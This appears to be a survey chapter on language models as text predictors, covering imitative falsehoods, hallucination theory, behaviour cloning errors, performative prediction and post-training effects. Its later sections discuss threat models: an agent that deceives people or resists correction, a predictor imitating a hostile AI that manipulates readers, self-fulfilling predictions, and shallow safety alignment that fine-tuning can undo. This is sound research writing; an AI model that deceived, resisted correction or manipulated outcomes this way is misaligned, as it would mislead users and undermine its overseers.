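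Researchers also confuse these aims when they interpret experiments. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a text predictor should give "are" and "is" probabilities that match their frequency in writing. But if it is asked which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" nearly every time, if that is the more frequent word. Wagner and Abend point out that some researchers have treated such a difference between a model's probabilities and its answers as a defect in the model. In their view, asking a model to state probabilities in words is the only method that aims at the probabilities of events, and how well it works depends on the model.

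### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high probability under the training text. GPT-3 also made other kinds of error, such as giving 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication. Better training should reduce errors like this, but Lin and colleagues expected models that predict text better to produce more imitative falsehoods.

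For TruthfulQA (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as true, and they scored separately whether the answer was informative. A human participant who could search the internet gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

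GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column makes the decline less alarming. The small models scored well on truth partly because their answers contained so little information. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed from 1.3 billion parameters upwards, but answers that were informative and false, which are the most likely to mislead someone, became much more common.

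Filtering the questions against the largest GPT-3 would have lowered its score, but this does not fully explain why larger models were less truthful. Truthfulness also fell with size on the unfiltered questions. In a separate family of models not used in the filtering, it fell from 43.6% to 26.8% as size increased. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, so the wording of the original questions probably did not cause their lower scores.

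The 175-billion-parameter model gave true answers 58.1% of the time after a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12.5% of the time after one that discouraged it. However, most of the gain from the helpful prompt came from non-committal replies, since only 21.4% of the answers after that prompt were both true and informative.

The inverse trend between size and truthfulness seems limited to plain text predictors. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including some trained on human preferences and one with a web browser. These models did better, and truthfulness increased with size among the largest of them. An Anthropic model showed the earlier decline with size only when its developers left out a training step that built a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers into the model.

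TruthfulQA is now a poor test of the newest models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on them. The phrasing can also reveal which answers are true, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues from truthfulness tests. Its instructions for new test items call for false answers that contain two negations and a hedge, so that these words would no longer identify the true answers.

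A more recent experiment, on the small model Minerva-7B, suggests that a model can make such errors even when it has learned the truth. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) combined 25 facts with five ways of asserting the matching falsehood. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, mostly when the question took the falsehood for granted. In 25 of those cases, the researchers could read the correct word from the model's internal activity while it was giving the wrong answer. It answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly. The result is consistent with the wording of the question causing the errors, but a test of one small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

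### Faulty code in the prompt

Bugs in code provide clearer evidence, because a program can check the output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code from GitHub. The researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by examples of code that either were correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

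Text prediction explains this well. On GitHub, a file with careless mistakes near the top probably has more further down, so mistakes in the prompt are evidence that more are likely to follow, and the larger model is better at using that evidence.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" counts a model as misaligned, rather than incompetent, if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A rather than B. Codex was able to write better code, since it did so when its prompt contained good examples. The researchers assumed that it could also recognise an instruction to write correct code after a little fine-tuning. Bugs in the prompt might instead have confused Codex because they were unfamiliar, but the researchers thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub is full of such bugs.

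Later work is consistent with both explanations. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four open models the first part of a program and tested the completed programs. When the first part was sound, 41.1% to 54.9% of programs passed, but when it contained a potential bug, only 0.5% to 3.1% did, fewer than when the models started from nothing (3.9% to 9.3%). This test is harder than the one for Codex because the model has to repair or work around the bug to pass. The researchers suspected that the models overlooked small changes in the code, or had seen few examples of programmers working around a bug.

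*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed code with the same bug that the code's programmers had made and later fixed. Training data often contain both the buggy and the fixed versions. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025, and developers now also train models to write code that passes tests, which penalises a copied bug if a test catches it.

### Training a predictor to follow instructions

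OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, was an early attempt to close the gap they saw between predicting text and following instructions. Their reward model r learned from pairs of answers to a prompt x, where contractors preferred y₁ to y₂, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. They then trained the language model π to maximise

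E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first term rewards answers that the contractors would probably like. The second penalises the model for moving far from π₀, the version that had learned only from demonstrations. The last term, where z is ordinary training text, is the old text prediction objective. Ouyang and colleagues added it to InstructGPT's training because the model had become worse at some standard language tests.

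Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave true and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often, although the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

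The new objective did not fully match even its designers' aims. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first during training but put the other two first in the final evaluation, and said the latter priority was what they really cared about. The reward model was also imprecise. It correctly predicted only 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose data it had not been trained on.

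### Why predictors state falsehoods that nobody wrote

Many of the false answers that language models give are not copied from any text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

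In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a good enough text predictor has to produce some false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule lets anyone work out from one another, such as who had a tuna sandwich where, and why. They assume that documents come independently from a fixed source, that each contains at most one such fact, that the model generates text without a prompt, and, roughly, that no claim missing from the training text is much more likely to be true than the other missing claims.

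The model must also be calibrated. In this setting, if the model gives each of a group of claims a certain probability, those claims together must be as common in real text as in the model's output. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some true facts never appeared in the training text. The chance that the next real document contains one is close to the share of training documents whose fact appeared exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics.
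2. A calibrated model must leave about that much probability for claims it has not seen. Otherwise it would produce the familiar facts more often than real text does.
3. Among unseen claims, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the model has no means of telling them apart. Almost all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

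hallucination rate ≥ F − M − 300 T/H − 7/√n

Here F is the share of facts that appeared exactly once, M is the miscalibration, T is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. Suppose a million posts describe people's lunches, and half of the posts state a fact that appears only once. If M is 0.05 and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44%.

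F is small for facts that appear many times in the training data, so the bound permits a hallucination rate near zero for them. Most publications appear in many places, yet invented references are one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem does not explain these errors and suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the language model as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the judge is wrong at a rate J, then

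error rate of the model ≥ 2J − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time implies that the model's own output is wrong at least 20% of the time, less the two corrections. With birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a fifth of the birthdays in a very large training set appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

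Minimizing the log loss makes δ small. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum has no such imbalance. The training that makes the model a good predictor therefore also produces the errors.

The theory covers a different failure from the one TruthfulQA measures. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth. It counts anything the source of the documents might contain as a "fact." If that source is the web, the knuckle myth is a fact, and a model that repeats it is not hallucinating in the framework's sense.

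Wagner and Abend object to the calibration assumption, arguing that a system that answers questions should always give its best answer rather than spread its answers in proportion to its confidence. Their objection limits what the theorem implies about assistants, but it does not undermine the theorem for base models, where calibration follows from the training objective. Always giving the best answer also would not prevent errors on the birthday question, because a model with no information that always picks the same date will be wrong 364 times in 365 unless it can decline to answer.

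### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

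"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −9, compared with +0.003 under ordinary scoring.

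The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that these tests keep models hallucinating rests on an argument about developers' incentives, not on an experiment. One reason to take it seriously is that developers use similar scoring in training. When Olmo 3 was trained on mathematics, for example, an honest "I don't know" received no more reward than a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues made the case again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, and wrote that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates for three leading models of mid-2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36%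 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% and declined only about 6%. The large differences between models suggest that hallucination depends a good deal on developers' choices, and not just on the statistics of prediction.

### Does abstaining solve the problem?

Kalai and colleagues largely accept that these problems need not apply to an assistant, since it is not a base model. They write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", and describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens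 calibration, as happened with GPT-4.

Telling models to abstain can also make them decline questions they could answer, though. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was missing or inadequate. On a set of 50 items, GPT-4o and its smaller version stopped hallucinating, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 still hallucinated on 6% of items. The test is too small to give precise rates.

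Abstention also works better against invented birthdays than against myths. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Suppose a model's confidence follows its training text, and it answers only when it is more than 50% confident. It will decline to give an obscure person's birthday, but it will still say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis if it gives that answer a probability of 70%. To prevent this, post-training has to correct the answer or base the model's confidence on something better than how often people repeat a claim. The Minerva experiment gives some hope, since the correct word was usually present inside the model.

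Even with good confidence estimates, the right threshold for answering depends on the use. A pharmacist checking a dose may want no answer unless the model is at least 99% confident, while someone trying to remember the name of a film will be happy with a guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does in practice, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. So they want the threshold stated in the prompt, where one model could adjust to each use.

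## Predictors used to choose actions

A pharmacist who asks a model about a dose reads the answer before acting on it. Software can carry out whatever action the model predicts without anyone reading the prediction first. The action then changes the situation, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

The simplest way to build such a system is to record an expert at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and perform whatever action it predicts. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. A model that predicts grandmasters' moves can play chess this way, and Olmo 3 Instruct learned to write tool calls from recorded episodes in much the same way. A model that predicts the expert more accurately is usually a better substitute, but even a perfect predictor can act badly.

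### Self-delusion

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Write Θ for the box with the prize, a for the box opened, and O = 1 for finding the prize. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time. The model therefore learns that P(a) = 1/2 and P(O = 1 | a) = 1, and both are correct predictions about the expert. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

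P(Θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The zero is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2.

When the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. This choice becomes part of the model's input, where it looks exactly like a choice by the expert. The same calculation then gives a probability of 1 that box 1 holds the prize, as it would have for box 2 if the model had picked that one, but the model will find a frog half the time.

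The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(a). The prize's location had no influence on the random choice, so the choice is no evidence about the location, and each box keeps its probability of 1/2:

P(O = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(Θ = 1) + 0 × P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. It comes from a hidden confounder, a factor that influences both the action and its result but is missing from the data. Here, it is the prize's location. More records of the same kind would not help, because the model would only learn P(O = 1 | a) = 1 more exactly.

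The error can also persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that copies the expert has to work out from the payouts which machine is best.

Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is a bad one, so the model should lower its probability that machine 3 is the best. But an expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best. If the model treats its own pick as an expert's, it counts both the pick and the loss as evidence, and the probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it counts only the loss, and the probability falls to 1/13.

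In one simulated run of 20 rounds, the model that counted its own picks as evidence chose the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. Another run also settled on a bad machine, and a third found the best one. When the model treated its picks as interventions, it chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs.

Language models have the same problem because they process their own words and the user's as one stream of tokens. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who wrote a research paper, has no information, and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model then treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in later sentences.

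The problem disappears when the model's input includes everything the expert's choice depended on. If a label shows which box holds the prize, the choice adds no information, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings because the input almost fully reveals the hidden factor. For example, a model with the paper's title page in its prompt does not have to infer who the author is.

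When the factor stays hidden, they propose a different kind of training, called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's action, then takes its own action, and the task continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden factor, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training program scores the model's prediction against that. The model chooses its own actions during training without knowing the factor, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about it.

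This requires an expert to be present during training. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because if the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 2 may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Practice can correct the false confidence without an expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five were random and known only to the experts. In the records, the padlock always opened once the expert had set these five, so the model predicted success whatever settings it chose for them. The researchers then let the model play, labelled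 the games it failed as failures, and trained it further on the games it had played.

The paper's measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18 with practice. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice could not reveal the secret settings.

### Compounding error

A model that has the same information as the expert will still make ordinary mistakes, and these matter more when the model acts. If it only predicts, a mistake affects only that prediction, because the expert makes the real move and the next input is normal. If it acts, the mistake may lead to a situation that the expert would have avoided and that the training data do not cover. For example, data from a driver who always stays in lane do not show how to steer back onto the road.

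Suppose the model errs with probability e at each step of a task with T steps, and that after its first error it gets everything wrong. The chance that the first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t − 1), and the model then loses T − t + 1 steps. Its expected loss is

Σ (T − t + 1) × e(1 − e)^(t − 1), summed over t from 1 to T

When e is small, this is roughly e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or eT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues use this argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) to explain Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that the loss is at most on the order of eT². The loss can also never exceed T.

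With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the model has a 9.5% chance of making any error and loses 4.9 steps on average. If it could recover immediately from each error, it would lose only 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average loss without recovery to 18.8 steps, almost four times as much.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this squared growth in every case, even if it can get advice from the expert while it practises. Training gives the learner no information about what the expert would do in a situation that never came up, or about where the learner's own actions would lead there.

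Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more hopeful result under assumptions that fit language models better. The model must use the same weights at every step, so that training on one step also helps with others. Some setting of those weights must also reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Under these conditions, training with log loss can remove the dependence on task length, provided that the score for the whole task has a fixed range.

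The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log loss is the sum of their log losses. Minimizing that sum finds the model that gives the highest probability to entire demonstrations. Minimizing the number of steps the model gets wrong does not guarantee this.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the guarantee for generated text. Suppose a scoring rule gives each complete output a mark between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average mark falls short of the expert's by at most

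√(2 log(K/δ) / n)

where K is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear. With a million candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.02.

The earlier arithmetic still holds. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps and cannot recover still loses about five steps in a sequence of 100. The new result is that enough demonstrations can keep a model close to the expert over the whole sequence, however long it is. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the gap between copy and expert did not grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It was also largely independent of length in text generation, though this result was less clear. In theory, the gap can still grow with the square of the length if the expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward.

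The requirement that the model class contain the expert is hard to meet. A model of limited size cannot exactly reproduce everyone who writes on the internet, and a robot that sees only the current camera image cannot copy a driver who remembers the last road sign. Rohatgi and colleagues studied such cases by measuring a squared distance between the distributions of the model's outputs and the expert's. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε², training on next-token log loss may produce one with a squared distance on the order of ε²T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. For 100 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the squared distance could be 0.1 instead of 0.001.

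A proof shows that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can suffer this growth. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method is too slow to be practical. Another proof shows that, for a simple class of language models, no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth if a standard conjecture in cryptography is true.

Copying physical movements can be harder still, because a copied steering angle is always slightly off and an unstable system magnifies the error. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a tenth of a millimetre becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of such tasks, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements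 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this as a reason to seek remedies outside the learning procedure. These are worst-case results, however, and the simulated walking robot did not show such growth.

The simple model of compounding also assumes that the error rate stays constant, which is not true of some language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the chance that it had made no mistakes was below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99%, the chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

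To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors have this effect because the models were trained to predict text, which is also the likely reason that Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples.

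Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Developers usually train such models on the models' own graded attempts, which fits the padlock result, but writing out the steps may be enough to explain the difference. Length alone does not cause the failures. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter correct over as many turns as it takes for a running total to go wrong, because they only had to add one each turn.

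### Predictions that change what they predict

The prize in the box stays where it is whatever the model predicts. Other predictions affect the outcome itself. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from acting on its predictions. The loss in use is then

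PR(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts only the predictions.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, which works equally well as a bank with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of a group of risky customers would default at the standard interest rate. For every 10 percentage points by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%, it raises the interest rate enough to add two points to the default rate:

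actual default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

The bank first forecasts that 70% of the group will default and raises the interest rate accordingly, and 74% default. It retrains its model on these results and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The next default rate is 74.96%, and with further retraining the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. The forecast would pass any accuracy check, even though the bank's response to it causes five percentage points of the default rate. A criminal risk score could have the same effect if judges used it to lengthen sentences and longer sentences increased reoffending.

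Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In the bank's case, each round shrinks the gap to a fifth of its size. If changing the forecast moved the default rate by a larger amount than the forecast changed, the gap would grow each round.

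Even a stable forecast may not have the lowest loss. Suppose the bank also has a group of safe customers, of whom 30% would default at the standard rate, and its response works in reverse for them, reducing their defaults. The stable forecasts for the two groups are 75% and 25%, with an average squared error of 0.1875. If the bank instead forecasts 83.3% and 16.7%, the actual default rates are 76.7% and 23.3%, and the error falls to 0.1833. These forecasts are exaggerated, but they have a lower error because they push each group towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

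The bank's retraining does not reward this exaggeration, because it fits each new forecast to past results. A method that tested different forecasts on customers and kept the one with the lowest error would reward it.

A prediction can also be meant to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. If doctors prevent every case the model predicts, all those predictions turn out to be false, so accuracy is the wrong measure of the model's value. The review contrasts such uses with a "mitigation view", in which developers model people's responses to predictions and correct for them.

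The same loop can occur more slowly in language models when their output ends up on the web and in later training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on this text would only confirm the earlier model's delusions.

### Is a predictor safer than an agent?

Despite these problems, some researchers have argued that a pure predictor is safer than an agent. They define an agent as any system that chooses its outputs for their effects, with or without tools. Such a system might deceive people or resist correction if that served its goal. A pure predictor outputs whatever is most likely to come next, regardless of the consequences.

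Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give several reasons to expect this of models trained only on text prediction. Training scores each prediction separately, on text that already exists, so it does not directly reward a prediction for making later ones easier. Predicting well is also a simple goal to specify for a model that already represents the world, while a goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated. They think this makes training less likely to produce a model that has some other goal and predicts well only to get through training.

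"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) proposes getting useful work from a predictive model by conditioning it, for example by describing a situation in which capable people do research and having the model predict what those people write. The paper describes this as the safest way then known to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

Hubinger and colleagues also name serious dangers, including that the model may predict the output of an AI system instead of a person. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by a human in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. The same could happen with research. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that people will solve a certain problem this year. It also assigns a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish a false solution to manipulate readers. Given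 a prompt in which a solution has appeared, the odds are 100 to 1 that the AI wrote it, so the model will predict the AI's text. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for anything that no group of humans could produce.

Another danger is that predictions can be self-fulfilling. Investors who read a forecast that shares will fall may sell, causing the fall. A model's predictions never influenced the older text it was trained on, so training neither rewards nor penalises accounting for such influence. A model that did account for it might output the prediction that makes the world easiest to predict, as the bank's exaggerated forecasts do. One proposed remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this, partly because the model may predict that other predictors will anticipate its output.

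A third danger arises when people use a predictor to choose actions. Suppose a program lists possible actions, has the model predict what a camera would show after each one, and carries out the action whose predicted footage shows the happiest-looking people. Even if every prediction is accurate, the program will favour actions that make people look happy on camera over actions that make them happy. The model only predicts, but the program uses its predictions to select outcomes, so the whole system is an agent.

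This severely limits the argument, because using a predictor in practice often involves such a selection. Even without a search, a prompt for the next move of someone who succeeds at a task favours actions that lead to success. People pursue goals, so accurate predictions of their behaviour include plans, threats and deceptions, which software may then carry out.

The argument also does not cover accidents. Self-delusion and compounding error can occur in a model that has no goal of its own. If a model wrongly guesses that a backup exists and deletes the original files, the owner loses as much as in a deliberate attack.

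Making a predictor better at acting can also remove the property that was supposed to make it safe. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond choose two more and win, while half of those who start with a heart win, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose two more and win.

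Further training on the model's own winning games corrects this. The model always follows one diamond with two more, so the share of winning games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this training produces an optimal strategy in any finite task of this kind, as long as the original model gives every action some chance. The training makes the model more competent by selecting its actions for their results.

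Hubinger and colleagues are wary of training a model on its own outputs, because this makes the model more likely to predict AI systems and to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately leave some of a predictor's limitations in place to restrain powerful models, but did not test this.

The argument is strongest for a base model that answers modest questions for a careful reader, but most people use assistants. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings is still a predictor, and that the training only changes which kind of text it predicts. They cite a proof that this holds in the ideal case if training penalizes moving away from the base model, as InstructGPT's objective does. In practice, such training often makes outputs much less varied than the proof implies.

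## What post-training changes in a text predictor and what it leaves

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by adjusting its weights. It uses far less data than base training did, so it may leave much of the text predictor in place. A behaviour that post-training only suppressed could return when people repurpose the assistant or train it further.

### Wrappers

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model learned from trillions of tokens, so when fine-tuning stops a behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the ability is gone or merely unused. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small models on artificial tasks with known rules. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter appears in a string, mainly using the letter a,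 and then fine-tuned it to count b's.

Jain and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. Some or all of the strings had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the number of b's by counting the a's as before and adding one. They call the added step a wrapper. If f(x) is the output of the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small change such as adding one. When only 0.1% of the model's earlier training on counting had involved b's, it tended to use the shortcut and failed on strings where the shortcut did not work. When b's had been more common in that training, the model usually learned to count them properly, unless the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning string.

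Several tests showed that the model still had its old ability to count a's, hidden by fine-tuning. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's accuracy at counting a's and reduced its accuracy at counting b's. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the model's internal activity. When the researchers retrained the model to count a's, it took about 3,000 steps to become fully accurate, a modest saving over the 4,500 needed by a model that had previously learned only to count b's. Models that had more training on b's before fine-tuning recovered much faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps.

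In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues taught models that write children's stories to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, an automatic classifier still found twists in 12% of the stories. It found the same percentage for a control model that had never trained on stories with twists, so a behavioural test would not have distinguished the two. But after 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model included one in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

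These models are tiny, and the result depends on how they were trained. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation. Still, *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) reports similar evidence from large models asked for random numbers. A base model produces many different patterns of numbers, depending on the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning settled on one pattern that the base model could already produce, and reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among the same favoured numbers.

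### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in a reply where safety training makes a difference. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the predictions of a chat model and its base model at each token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

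D(k) = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / p₀(v) ]

Here p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v at position k, p₀(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time. If we count only whether the reply opens with a refusal, the divergence is 1.14. If the base model later gives the next word of the refusal a probability of 95% and the chat model gives it 97%, the divergence there is only 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

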